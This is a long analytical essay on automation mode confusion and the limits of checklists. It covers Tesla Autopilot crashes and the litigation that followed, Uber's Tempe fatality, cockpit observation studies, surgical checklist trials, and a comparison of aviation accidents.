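McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, or roughly one on every 100-mile commute. He often pulled over and shifted into Park and back into Drive, which the car treated as a new drive, so he could switch Autopilot on again. On average he had it back on within two and a half minutes. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout, and one more chime would have caused another.

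Tesla's records therefore showed that the driver constantly broke the procedure. An airline that saw a pilot do this would probably retrain him, but Tesla did nothing beyond the automatic lockouts.

The prompts also depended on whether the driver's hands were on the wheel, which is a poor measure of attention. According to Tesla, the sensor detected McGee's hands during the last 20 seconds, so the car registered him as complying while he looked for his phone. Like the barcode scanner at UCSF, which compared the tablets with a wrong order, the sensor worked properly but could not have caught the error.

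### Williston and Tempe

Investigators had already found this weakness. On 7 May 2016 another Model S, with Autopilot on, hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the driver, Joshua Brown, died. The car did not brake or warn him about the truck, and he did nothing to avoid it. In the 37 minutes before the crash, the car had detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds and had warned him seven times to hold it, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla's Autopilot Alerted Driver to Retake Wheel Seven Times* (2017). He could keep Autopilot on without paying attention. Less than two minutes before the crash he raised the cruise speed, which reset the timer that counted how long his hands had been off the wheel.

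The NTSB named two probable causes, the truck driver's failure to give way and Brown's inattention, which it traced to overreliance on the automation. According to the safety magazine ISHN, the NTSB also found that monitoring the steering wheel was not an effective way to keep drivers engaged, and that drivers would go on misusing such systems unless the systems worked only in the conditions they were designed for. In *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the NTSB recommended that manufacturers fix both problems. It sent the recommendations to six carmakers, and Tesla did not reply.

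The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator that can require recalls, had taken a milder view after the Williston crash and found no defect in Autopilot. It noted that the system required the driver's continual attention and that Tesla had since added the strikeout rule. McGee's car had that rule, but he got around it with the gear selector.

A death in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 suggests that hiring an operator to watch the road does not solve the problem either. An Uber test vehicle, driving itself at night, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. It had detected her more than five seconds earlier but kept changing how it classified her, and it sounded an alert only a fraction of a second before the impact. The operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over when necessary, had been looking at a phone, and the NTSB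 faulted her for it. But Uber had given her a task that, according to Bainbridge in 1983, even motivated people cannot keep up for long, and its car did not alert her in time.

### The 2023 recall

NHTSA later changed its position. In *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), it reviewed 956 Tesla crashes and set aside about half because the data were thin, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was not involved. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla had hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard, as happened at Key Largo. The agency concluded that Autopilot encouraged confidence because it did a lot of the driving and was easy to switch on, but that its checks on the driver were weak. This left a gap between what drivers expected and what the system could do. NHTSA counted at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable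 misuse had apparently played a part.

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 by sending them new software. Its filing accepted that the controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse" and described the remedy as a way to improve warnings and reduce mode confusion. Even so, Tesla said it disagreed with the agency's findings, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024). PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) describes the main changes:

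- On the Model 3 and Model Y, the alerts became larger and moved closer to the driver's line of sight.
- Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week.

The recall did not stop drivers from using Autopilot on roads like Card Sound Road.

NHTSA opened a new inquiry in April 2024 into whether the recall had worked. When it tested the software, it could not find a difference in when the warnings began. It asked Tesla how the company had used human behaviour to test the fix, as Fortune (2024) reported, and said it would examine whether the warnings were adequate when something covered the camera that watches the driver. Part of the remedy required the owner to opt in, and a driver could easily reverse it, according to ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*.

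The agency also counted 20 crashes after the recall, but that count is hard to interpret without a rate per mile or a comparison with the months before. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists nearly 99% of the cars as having received the software update by January 2026, but that figure doesn't show whether their drivers pay more attention.

The one-week suspension is the part most likely to have changed McGee's behaviour. Tesla objected that with a longer penalty his strikeouts would have fallen on different days, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been off on 25 April. Bloom found this partly persuasive, but reasoned that he would either have driven more carefully to keep Autopilot or driven as before and probably lost it. Both outcomes would have made the crash less likely. He could still have dropped his phone while steering by hand, although a driver who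 has to steer is less likely to reach down for it.

### The driver or the design

Tesla argued that McGee alone was responsible, and his own admissions strongly supported that argument. He had said that driving safely was his job even with Autopilot on, that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash, and that he would have seen the signs if he had looked up. He had also overridden the cruise control's speed limit. People dropped phones and looked away from the road before Autopilot existed, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without it. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have crashed in a car without Autopilot. Tesla also offered tests on other manufacturers' cars as evidence that no 2019 model could have prevented this collision.

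The plaintiffs did not deny that McGee had been negligent. They argued that Tesla had made his negligence more likely by letting Autopilot run on a road the manual excluded, relying on a steering-wheel sensor to judge attention, and encouraging people to think the system could do more than it could. General Motors (GM) already limited its comparable system to suitable highways, though Tesla replied that GM's system needed stricter limits because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel. On marketing, the plaintiffs pointed to the name "Autopilot" and to a Tesla commercial stating that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said in 2017 that owners would be able to sleep in their moving cars in about two years.

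The evidence supports the design argument better than the marketing one. Nothing showed that McGee had seen the commercial, and he did not think Musk's statements had affected his decision to buy the car. A Tesla survey in Germany found that 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself. That share is worrying, but most drivers had not taken the name literally. By contrast, the lack of a limit on where Autopilot would run affected this drive directly, because McGee would have had to steer if Autopilot had been unavailable on Card Sound Road.

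Florida law gave McGee's expectations unusual weight because plaintiffs there can prove a design defective by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, without proposing a better design. Bloom wrote that McGee's careless driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly as he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). She dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, and sent the claims of defective design and failure to warn to trial.

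### The verdict and the appeal

On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. The Express Tribune (2025) reported that McGee was not a defendant and will not pay the rest of the compensation, because the plaintiffs had sued him separately and settled. The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash* reports that the jury blamed the technology for letting McGee take his eyes off the road and then failing to warn him that the road was ending.

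The percentages record how eight jurors divided the blame after less than a day of deliberation. They don't measure how much each factor contributed to the crash or show whether a different warning would have prevented it.

Tesla said it would appeal, and that even if it lost it would owe only $172 million, because the two sides had agreed before the trial to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. According to IEN's *Jury Orders Tesla to Pay More than $240 Million in Autopilot Crash*, the plaintiffs replied that the limit was based on the whole compensatory award, not just Tesla's share, so Tesla would still owe the full $243 million.

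By 2026 the case was before the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court. *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say* (Kang, 2026) reported in July that business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce had urged the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that it could discourage innovation. In September the plaintiffs answered that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that safety claims about Autopilot had misled McGee (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, had caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

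## How checklists perform when they are observed and tested

Airlines and hospitals have no record of checklist use comparable to Tesla's records, which captured every warning that George McGee ignored. No machine logs whether a pilot looked at a gauge before answering a checklist item. Researchers have therefore watched crews from inside the cockpit, compared patients before and after hospitals introduced a checklist, and put pilots and surgical teams through simulated emergencies.

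### Sixty ordinary flights

Airline crews deviate from written procedure about 15 times on an average flight, according to *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (2010) by Key Dismukes, a human-factors scientist at NASA, and Ben Berman, an airline pilot. Between 2005 and 2008, Berman sat behind the pilots on 60 flights at three airlines, though one airline accounted for only two of the flights. He read the airline's manual beforehand, took notes during the flight and wrote a narrative afterwards, from which the researchers listed every deviation.

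They counted even trivial ones, and mostly avoided the word "error" because a pilot can have a good reason to depart from procedure. A controller's message may matter more than a routine callout, for example. The total was 899:

- **Monitoring (391):** a pilot made a callout late or not at all, skipped a required cross-check, or was not watching the aircraft.
- **Primary procedures (314):** a pilot set a system wrongly, entered the wrong data, planned poorly or failed to coordinate with the other pilot or air traffic control.
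- **Checklists (194):** a pilot skipped an item, answered it without looking, or ran the list at a bad time.

The number of deviations per flight ranged from one to 38. Crews that deviated often before takeoff also tended to do so later in the flight, so part of the variation probably came from the pilots' habits. Pilots flying together for the first time averaged 22 deviations, compared with 14 for those who had flown together before, but only eight pairs were new. Crews running late did no worse than the rest.

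One callout accounted for about 140 of the monitoring departures. When an aircraft is 1,000 feet from the altitude where it should level off, the pilot monitoring must say so. A chime sounds at almost the same moment, and pilots often waited for it. Dismukes and Berman estimated that crews missed the callout about a third of the time. The callout is useful because it doesn't depend on the automation. If nobody has set the automation to level off, there may be no chime, and a pilot who relies on it will say nothing. The nurse in "A 2013 hospital overdose" made a similar mistake when she treated the scanner's agreement with the order as an independent check.

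### Why skilled pilots answer without looking

In the do-then-confirm method, pilots first set the controls from memory, which they call a flow, and then confirm the settings with a checklist. The most common checklist failure, with 48 cases, was skipping the flow and setting the controls while reading the list. This is quicker, but it turns two checks into one, and nobody does the items that appear only in the flow. Some airlines made this more likely. One checklist repeated nearly everything in the flow before it, and people find it hard to check the same thing carefully twice in a few minutes.

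In 43 cases a pilot responded to a checklist item without looking at it, or looked and still got it wrong. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes a captain who was looking down at his flight bag when the first officer read out "Doors?" He answered "Closed", but a cargo door was open, and the first officer caught the error. Another captain looked straight at a switch that was off and answered "On".

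Dismukes and Berman attributed these answers to the way practice changes a task. A pilot who has found a switch in the right position on hundreds of flights expects to find it there again, and at a brief glance he may see what he expects. He may also mistake a memory of setting the switch on an earlier flight that morning for a memory of setting it on this one. The spoken answer can become automatic, so that he gives it without looking. Reading each item deliberately feels slow to someone who knows the list by heart, especially when the crew is hurrying to leave.

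Pilots rarely find out that their checking has become careless, because the switch is nearly always set correctly and a careless check usually has the same result as a careful one. A pilot knows at once that he has landed badly, but gets no such feedback when he stops looking at the pressurisation panel. This can happen to pilots who aren't lazy, so Berman and Dismukes thought that telling pilots to follow procedures would do little to prevent it.

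Crews also drifted from the stabilised-approach rule, which could have saved both flights in "Turkish Airlines 1951 and Asiana 214". Nine of the 60 flights reached the airline's final checking height, 1,000 or 500 feet, without being stabilised. One crew went around, as the rule required, and eight continued. All eight got the aircraft under control before landing, but one did so only at 200 feet and touched down too far along the runway. Each such landing makes the next crew a little more confident that continuing will work again. Five of the eight were stable by 500 feet, so the researchers wondered whether a 1,000-foot limit was realistic. They thought the worst arrangement was a strict rule that managers expect pilots to bend when the flight is late.

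Their remedies were mostly small and practical. Pointing at each item while answering slows a pilot down and draws the other pilot's eyes to the same place. Degani and Wiener had recommended this in 1990, and Berman singled out a first officer who did it. An item that covers several controls should require a separate answer for each. Some electronic checklists can sense whether a control is set, but only one of the 60 flights had such a checklist, so the study could not show whether they work better.

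### How often crews caught a departure

Somebody trapped only 161 of the 899 departures, or 18%. The rate depended heavily on the type:

| Departure | Seen | Caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All primary procedures | 314 | 111 | 35% |
| Wrong use of the panel for autopilot targets | 18 | 14 | 78% |
| System set wrongly | 62 | 32 | 52% |
| Wrong use of the flight management system | 40 | 16 | 40% |
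| Continuing an unstabilised approach | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| All checklists | 194 | 28 | 14% |
| Checklist never called for | 13 | 10 | 77% |
| Item answered without looking | 43 | 7 | 16% |
| Checklist recited from memory | 17 | 0 | 0% |
| All monitoring | 391 | 22 | 6% |
| Callout late or missing | 211 | 12 | 6% |
| Required cross-check skipped | 113 | 1 | 1% |

Crews were good at catching visible mistakes, such as a wrong number on a panel. They rarely caught a skipped check, which leaves nothing to see. A skipped check does no harm by itself, but it means there is one fewer safeguard against a later mistake.

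The table also combines two failures, missing a departure and noticing it but keeping quiet, because Berman could not tell them apart. Captains watching a first officer fly caught 27.9% of his departures, while first officers watching a captain caught 12.1%. In earlier simulator research, both captains and first officers most often said they had kept quiet because the error was too minor to mention. First officers were also less willing to speak when doing so would embarrass the captain. A mandatory callout can help because a first officer can make it as part of his job, without criticising the captain.

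Checklists sometimes worked as intended. One captain forgot to tune his navigation radio to the runway's landing beam, and the crew caught the mistake when they reached that item on the approach checklist.

The researchers followed up 518 departures from procedure on 31 flights. About 89% had no effect beyond weakening a safeguard, 2% led to further errors, and 8.5% put the aircraft in a state that the crew had to correct, such as the wrong speed or a system set wrongly.

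### What a single observer can establish

Dismukes and Berman acknowledged weaknesses in their method. With only one observer on each flight, they could not check whether a second person would have recorded the same things. Berman judged whether pilots were looking at an item by the direction of their heads, which only roughly shows where they were looking. He recorded more deviations from checklists and procedures on the aircraft he knew best, and he was busy writing notes when the crews were busiest. The crews knew he was there and may have been more careful than usual. The researchers did not interview the crews about what they had been thinking, and described their own psychological explanations as somewhat speculative.

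The 18% figure also does not measure the share of dangerous errors that airline crews catch, because Dismukes and Berman counted minor departures that an ordinary safety audit would ignore. They thought this was partly why their figure was lower than those of other researchers, who had found that crews trapped 36% of errors on observed airline flights and 63% in a simulator.

The researchers also estimated that pilots made errors in well under 1% of the cases where they could have. At one airline, a flight involved ten checklists with 197 challenges and responses. The average of 3.2 checklist departures per flight would be about 1.6% of those, and the rate is lower still because a pilot can get each item wrong in several ways. According to the researchers, a rate below 1% is about normal for many kinds of skilled work. But the average includes many easy items, so it can be low even when pilots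 often miss a few others, such as the 1,000-foot callout, which they missed a third of the time. A safety case that depends on one callout therefore needs the error rate for that callout.

### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals

Observers in the cockpit can count missed steps, but airline accidents are too rare for a study of 60 flights to show whether missed steps lead to deaths. Deaths and injuries are common enough in surgery to measure this. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the operating team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. They check who the patient is and where the surgeon will cut, introduce themselves by name and role, discuss what might go wrong, and count the sponges.

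Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to New Delhi and rural Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients treated before its introduction with 3,955 treated afterwards. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The gains remained significant whichever hospital the researchers left out, but results varied between hospitals. Complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5% in one and only from 10.1% to 9.7% in another.

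The study had no control group, so the hospitals might have improved for other reasons, although Haynes and colleagues kept it under a year to make this less likely. Staff may also have done better because they knew they were being studied (the Hawthorne effect). The researchers found the same improvement whether or not a data collector was in the operating theatre, but this is only weak evidence against the effect, because every team knew its hospital was trying out the checklist. Each hospital had also joined with a local leader and its managers' support, so none had to be pushed into taking part.

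### Ontario: the same idea by order

A much larger test came when Ontario began requiring hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of operations before each hospital adopted its list with three months afterwards, leaving a gap on either side of the adoption date. The study covered 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 operations. Deaths in hospital or within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

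The odds of death fell by an estimated 9%, and the data were compatible with anything from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. This does not prove that the list was useless, since a 9% fall would save many lives across a country. But the data do rule out a benefit close to the halving of deaths at the eight hospitals. Deaths did not fall significantly among higher-risk patients either. Among emergency patients, for example, the death rate went from 4.51% to 4.12%.

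The Ontario study had weaknesses too. Like the study by Haynes and colleagues, it compared results before and after the checklist was introduced, without a control group. It took complications from administrative records, which miss some of them but are more reliable for deaths. The hospitals also reported their own compliance, and nearly all of them put it at 98% or higher. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted those figures in an editorial, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

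Leape's doubt is reasonable, since Berman saw pilots run complete checklists without looking at the items. Urbach and colleagues cited a Dutch hospital where staff completed the whole checklist for only 39% of operations after it became compulsory. Deaths there fell only among patients whose teams had completed all of it. That comparison exaggerates the benefit, because a team operating on a dying patient is less likely to complete the checklist.

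### Why the results differ

Part of the gap between the two studies comes from differences in their patients. About 60% of Ontario's operations were day surgery, and a fifth were eye operations. Such low-risk patients have few complications for a checklist to prevent. Before the checklist, the eight pilot hospitals had more than twice Ontario's death rate, and some had not been giving antibiotics at the right time or confirming the patient's identity aloud. Across all eight, the share of patients given antibiotics correctly rose from 56% to 83%, which by itself could have prevented many infections.

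Some of the thousands of hospitals that have introduced checklists will see better results by luck, and those hospitals are more likely to publish. A study of nearly every hospital in Ontario found significantly fewer complications at six hospitals after they introduced checklists and significantly more at three. Urbach and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that no randomised trial had yet shown a surgical checklist to be effective. In 2015, Haugen and colleagues published a randomised trial in two Norwegian hospitals that found fewer complications with the list.

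The remaining explanation is that the list was never the active ingredient. Patient Safety Solutions' *What’s New in the Patient Safety World* describes a debate over whether the early gains came from the checklist or from the change in culture that accompanied it. The debate had started with an intensive-care programme led by the physician Peter Pronovost. His programme also used a short checklist, for inserting catheters into large veins. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use, according to The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*

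In *Reality Check for Checklists* (2009), the sociologists Charles Bosk and Mary Dixon-Woods, with Pronovost and another colleague, objected to journalists' tendency to credit the list. They argued that a checklist is a technical tool, while the obstacles to safe care are largely social, such as a nurse being unable to stop a doctor who skips a step. They thought hospitals that copied the list without the rest of the programme should not expect the same results.

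The figures from Haynes and colleagues offer some support for this. They tracked six safety steps, including antibiotics, identity checks and sponge counts. At one hospital in a rich country, staff carried out all six for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The checklist can't have caused that fall by reminding people of those six steps. The new team briefings may explain it, since none of the eight hospitals had held formal ones before, or some other change that nobody measured may.

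Ontario also fits the argument. The province required no team training, and Urbach and colleagues noted that, apart from the eight-hospital study, the large improvements had come from programmes that combined the checklist with extensive training or used a much longer set of lists. However, 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals reported some kind of special programme or education when they introduced the checklist, so the contrast with those programmes is not clear-cut.

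Checklists are also hard to separate from teamwork, because some of their items consist of teamwork. A surgeon who introduces herself and describes the difficult part of the operation is both following the checklist and briefing her team. It is more useful to distinguish surgeons who do this from those who only tick the box. Similarly, a pilot's callout protects the flight only if the other pilot listens and is willing to object.

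### Emergencies with a list and emergencies without a warning

The lists described so far are all for routine use, but Alexander Arriaga and colleagues tested lists for emergencies in a randomised trial in 2013. They put 17 operating-theatre teams, each with a mock surgeon, through 106 simulated crises in Boston, Medical Xpress (2013) reported. Each team handled half of its crises with checklists and half from memory. The crises included severe allergic reactions, heavy bleeding, air in the bloodstream and cardiac arrest, according to NEJM Clinician.

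The teams missed 6% of the life-saving steps with the lists and 23% without them, according to HealthDay. Every team did better with the lists, and 97% of participants said they would want the list used if they were the patient. This evidence is stronger than that of either hospital study because the researchers assigned the lists at random and compared each team with itself. An effect that large is also unlikely to be due to which teams happened to take part.

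But the trial used simulated patients and measured the steps teams completed, not survival. The teams had also come to a simulation centre, where they could expect something to go wrong, and they had lists ready. A crew on a night flight has no such preparation. In "Air France 447", the pilots had a suitable procedure but never used it. Arriaga's trial shows how much a written list helps a team that is using one, but not whether people under stress will think to use one.

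How well pilots recognise an emergency depends a good deal on whether they expect it. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that they regularly practised in training, where they always knew what was coming. When the emergencies came in the familiar way, the pilots responded correctly and in similar ways. When the same emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly between pilots.

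Eighteen pilots is a small sample. Pilots also know when they are in a simulator, so a session never surprises them completely. A real event would surprise them more, which strengthens the conclusion. Later simulator research has suggested that pilots cope better with unexpected events if their training has been varied and unpredictable, which a better-written checklist would not achieve.

Berman saw no sudden emergency in 60 flights, so his observations could not help answer this question. Yet his earlier research with Dismukes on accidents had found that a surprisingly large share began with a threat that left the crew very little time. The evidence on routine checklists therefore comes mostly from calm flights, and the evidence on emergency checklists comes mostly from people who were expecting trouble.

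### Wrong beliefs about the machine

These researchers measured whether people completed the steps, whether someone caught a departure from procedure, or whether patients were harmed. None of them tested whether a checklist can correct a false belief about a machine's mode. A crew can do every step and still misunderstand the automation, and an observer would record nothing wrong. Dismukes and Berman cited a simulator study in which experienced pilots often failed to notice mode changes, but that study was about how pilots monitor the displays and did not compare checklists.

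The closest evidence in their own work is about cabin pressure. The pressurisation system on a Boeing 737 has an automatic and a manual mode. In August 2005 maintenance staff apparently left the system on a Helios Airways 737 in manual, and the crew missed this when they prepared the cockpit and on two later checklists. As the aircraft climbed, a horn warned of low cabin pressure. The pilots apparently mistook it for the warning that an aircraft is not ready for takeoff, which uses the same horn on the ground. They lost consciousness, and all 121 people aboard died.

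Berman saw a harmless version of the same slip. A first officer forgot to put the pressurisation system into its flight mode, and the crew missed the error on two checklists that covered the panel. Both crews had a checklist that pointed them to the right place, but they saw what they expected to see. Most of the other errors with automation settings on his 60 flights were wrong entries, such as a wrong altitude, which the second pilot could compare with the controller's instruction. The second pilot would have nothing to compare if both pilots shared a mistaken belief about how a mode behaves.

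One part of the surgical checklist does test a belief directly. Before the anaesthetic, staff confirm that the patient has verified who they are and which operation they are having. The patient knows this without the paperwork, so their answer can reveal a mistake in it. Staff in the eight hospitals confirmed identity and site aloud in the theatre for 54% of patients before the checklist was introduced and 92% afterwards. Haynes and colleagues did not report operations on the wrong patient or the wrong site separately, so we don't know how many false beliefs the question corrected.

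Researchers could run the missing experiment in a simulator by having the automation change mode without warning and giving only half the crews a checklist that requires them to read out the mode and say what it will do next. Sarter and Woods planted mode surprises for twenty pilots to study what the pilots knew, but they did not compare checklists.

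## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares eight accidents by where the mismatch between machine and operator came from and where the procedure failed. Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302 have separate rows because their crews responded differently to the same fault.

| Case | Source of the mismatch | What the displays showed | Procedure available | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
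| Turkish Airlines 1951 | Fault: a false height put the autothrottle into a landing mode | RETARD, a correct label that two modes share | Stabilised-approach rule; no checklist for the fault | Rule not carried out; no such step for the fault |
| Asiana 214 | Pilot's own input, plus a design exception (no wakeup in HOLD) | HOLD, correctly | Mode callouts; stabilised-approach rule | Not carried out |
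| Air France 447 | Fault: iced speed probes | False speeds, misleading flight director bars, a stall warning that stopped during the stall | Unreliable-airspeed procedure | Never started |
| UCSF overdose | Doctor's own input, in a unit kept from an earlier order | Unit and number of tablets, correctly; two correct alerts | Dose alerts, pharmacist's review, barcode scan | Alerts overridden; scan carried out and insufficient |
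| USS John S. McCain | Crew's own input: an unnoticed transfer of steering | Station in control, correctly, in small text | Loss-of-steering procedure; no written steps for the transfer | First step skipped, the rest carried out on a false belief |
| Lion Air 610 | Fault: one false sensor, acting through MCAS | Stick shaker and conflicting speeds; nothing about MCAS | Runaway-stabiliser checklist | Never started |
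| Ethiopian 302 | The same fault | The same alarms; nothing about MCAS | The same checklist, with the FAA's additions | Carried out in part, and insufficient once the hand wheel would not turn |
| Key Largo | Driver's own input: the accelerator suspended the cruise control's braking | A correct text message 66 seconds before the crash | Manual's limits on roads; instruction to stay attentive | Not carried out |

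Four of these accidents began with a fault and four with something an operator typed, pressed or moved. In the second group, the input did what the person wanted but also had a side effect. The Asiana pilot got idle thrust but lost automatic speed control. McGee got more speed, but the cruise control stopped braking. The resident got 160 on her screen, but the software multiplied it. The McCain belongs in this group if, as the NTSB thought probable, someone at the lee helm took the steering while taking over the throttles. People tend to check whether an input did what they wanted, and in these cases that check would not have revealed the side effect.

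In five of the eight rows, the displays correctly showed the active mode, the unit or the station in control. Only the MAX crews had no indication at all of the system causing the trouble. Missing displays therefore explain few of these accidents, and it is harder to explain why people did not take in the displays that were correct.

### What a checklist can prevent

A checklist is good at catching a step that the crew knows but has left out, such as tuning the navigation radio on one of Berman's flights. The crew could correct that omission without understanding anything new.

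Ethiopian 302 shows how easily a crew can lose this protection. The pilots moved the cutout switches but left the autothrottle on. They were working from memory with the stick shaker going, so they had no list in front of them to remind them of the missing step. The U.S. crews who took off without flaps in 1987 and 1988 are a more awkward example, because the flaps were on their checklists.

A checklist can also catch a known setting that someone has left in the wrong position. A card for splitting the helm would probably have done so on the McCain, but the Helios crew missed the pressurisation switch on two checklists. The difference may be how predictable the answer is. The pressurisation switch is in the automatic position on nearly every flight, so a pilot can answer from habit, whereas a sailor who has just moved controls between stations has no habitual answer.

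Failed checks are common in accidents. The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) covers 26 airliner accidents, 20 serious incidents, 734 voluntary reports and observers' records of 9,155 ordinary flights. The FAA and the industry had set up the working group to update a 1996 study of how pilots work with automation. In almost 60% of the accidents, one pilot had failed to verify the other's inputs or actions, more than twice the share on the observed flights. In almost all the voluntary reports of flight management computer mistakes that the group examined, the crew had not compared what they entered with the clearance they had received. A checklist or callout could address that kind of error, because the pilots had the right answer available.

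### What a checklist cannot prevent

A non-normal checklist is of little use to a crew that has not recognised what state the aircraft is in. The first officer of Lion Air 610 was looking for the airspeed checklist while MCAS kept pushing the nose down. Recognising the fault may not be enough either, since the pilot monitoring on flight 447 named it but nobody started the procedure for it.

The Lion Air crew from Denpasar, who stopped MCAS without learning that it existed, are the best evidence against this limit. With a third pilot's help, they worked from a symptom, the aircraft trimming itself, to the right switches. The red button on the McCain would have worked similarly. Without knowing the cause, a crew can use a procedure that starts from something they can see or feel, but they are much less likely to find one that starts from the name of a fault.

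Crews also survive faults for which nobody has written a procedure. The working group cites a British Airways 777 that lost power on both engines just before landing at Heathrow in 2008. British investigators called the situation unprecedented and credited the crew with keeping the aircraft under control until it hit the ground. On a Malaysia Airlines 777 in 2005, a software error let the flight computers use data from an accelerometer already known to be faulty, and the manuals had no specific procedure for the upset that followed. In such cases, pilots relied on their knowledge and skill. Airlines told the group that faults without a checklist might be becoming more common, because modern cockpit systems depend on one another and manufacturers cannot test every combination of failures.

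A checklist also cannot cover an exception that its writers did not know about or chose to leave out. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, described an accident for which there had been no appropriate training, written guidance or documentation. The Turkish crew were in that position, because nothing in their manuals connected the left altimeter with the autothrottle. Disclosure by manufacturers is not always enough, however. The Asiana pilot had learned about the exception in HOLD from an instructor but did not think of it when it mattered.

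This claim has a limit, because following the stabilised-approach rule could have saved both flights even if nobody on board knew why the thrust was at idle. But crews often break the rule. On the flights that observers recorded for the working group, 87% of unstabilised approaches ended in a landing within all the normal limits, and another 10% in a safe landing that exceeded one of them, for instance by touching down slightly long. Only 3% of the crews went around, and 98% of those go-arounds exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. These figures help to explain why crews break the rule, since a pilot who does so nearly always lands safely, while one who obeys it has to fly a demanding manoeuvre that he rarely practises. Airlines that want crews to follow the rule therefore have to train them in go-arounds as well.

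A check that compares an action with an instruction won't catch an error in the instruction, as happened with the barcode scanner at UCSF. Similarly, a pilot on Flight 447 who followed the flight director bars, as Air France required, would have raised the nose during much of the stall warning. The dose alerts at UCSF avoid this weakness, as does asking a surgical patient about his operation, because both use information from outside the order. But such checks help only if people take them seriously.

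Some events also happen too quickly for a checklist to help. On flight 1951 and Asiana 214, the crew responded less than half a minute after the speed fell below its target. That was enough time to push the throttles forward, but not to read a checklist.

Memory items exist for such moments, and Ethiopian 302 is mixed evidence on whether they work. The crew quickly remembered the switches, but not to trim fully first or to reduce thrust. A drill for this kind of emergency probably has to be very short, and crews have to practise it with the alarms that accompany the fault.

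### Design remedies and their costs

**Clearer displays** are the cheapest change, and manufacturers have made some progress on them. According to the working group, some newer aircraft show the selected modes only on the primary flight display, so that pilots look there and not at the panel where they made the selection. Giving the 737's two RETARD modes different names would have removed an ambiguity on flight 1951, but it would not have made the pilots look at the display. *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots* (Albano, Fregnani and Andrade, 2022) cites an earlier study in which crews spent less than 5% of their viewing time on the mode annunciator.

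A label can also state a mode's consequence, not just its name. With "HOLD", the Asiana crew had to remember that nothing was controlling the speed. The Tesla case is discouraging because the car's message stated the consequence plainly and McGee drove on. A sound would make such a message harder to miss, but it would also compete with other sounds, and the MAX crews and the UCSF staff already had more alarms than they could use.

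Some airlines have tried to prevent mode confusion by making pilots call out every mode change, but others found this burdensome and distracting. When the working group analysed more than 2,200 observers' accounts of good and poor use of automation, it found that correct callouts and cross-checks did not fully protect crews from it. The pilots who avoided mode confusion knew more than the procedures required, briefed more thoroughly, and worked out beforehand what a mode would do. Several airlines told the group that they had overemphasised modes, and that their pilots risked paying attention to the mode labels and losing track of where the aircraft was going.

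The working group recommended better training and procedures in the near term and, in the longer term, fewer and simpler modes, with better feedback when they change. Removing a mode is the most thorough remedy because operators can no longer be confused by it. But most troublesome modes serve a purpose, including HOLD, backup manual steering and per-kilogram doses.

The vertical navigation modes of the Boeing 737 show why designers find it hard to simplify automation. One mode follows a planned descent path, and another holds a speed. If a tailwind is stronger than forecast, the aircraft may have to fly too fast to stay within 150 feet of the path. The system then switches automatically to the speed mode and lets the aircraft leave the path. Without this switch, the aircraft would have to exceed its speed limits or hand the problem to the pilots, perhaps with little warning. But when Albano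 and colleagues asked Brazilian pilots which modes had confused or surprised them, three of these vertical modes made up 61% of the answers. Most of those pilots flew the 737, so the figure shows little about other aircraft types.

Changing aircraft already in service is also expensive. The working group thought standardising existing cockpits might be unrealistic. It noted that accident rates were already so low that the cost of further safety changes was hard to justify.

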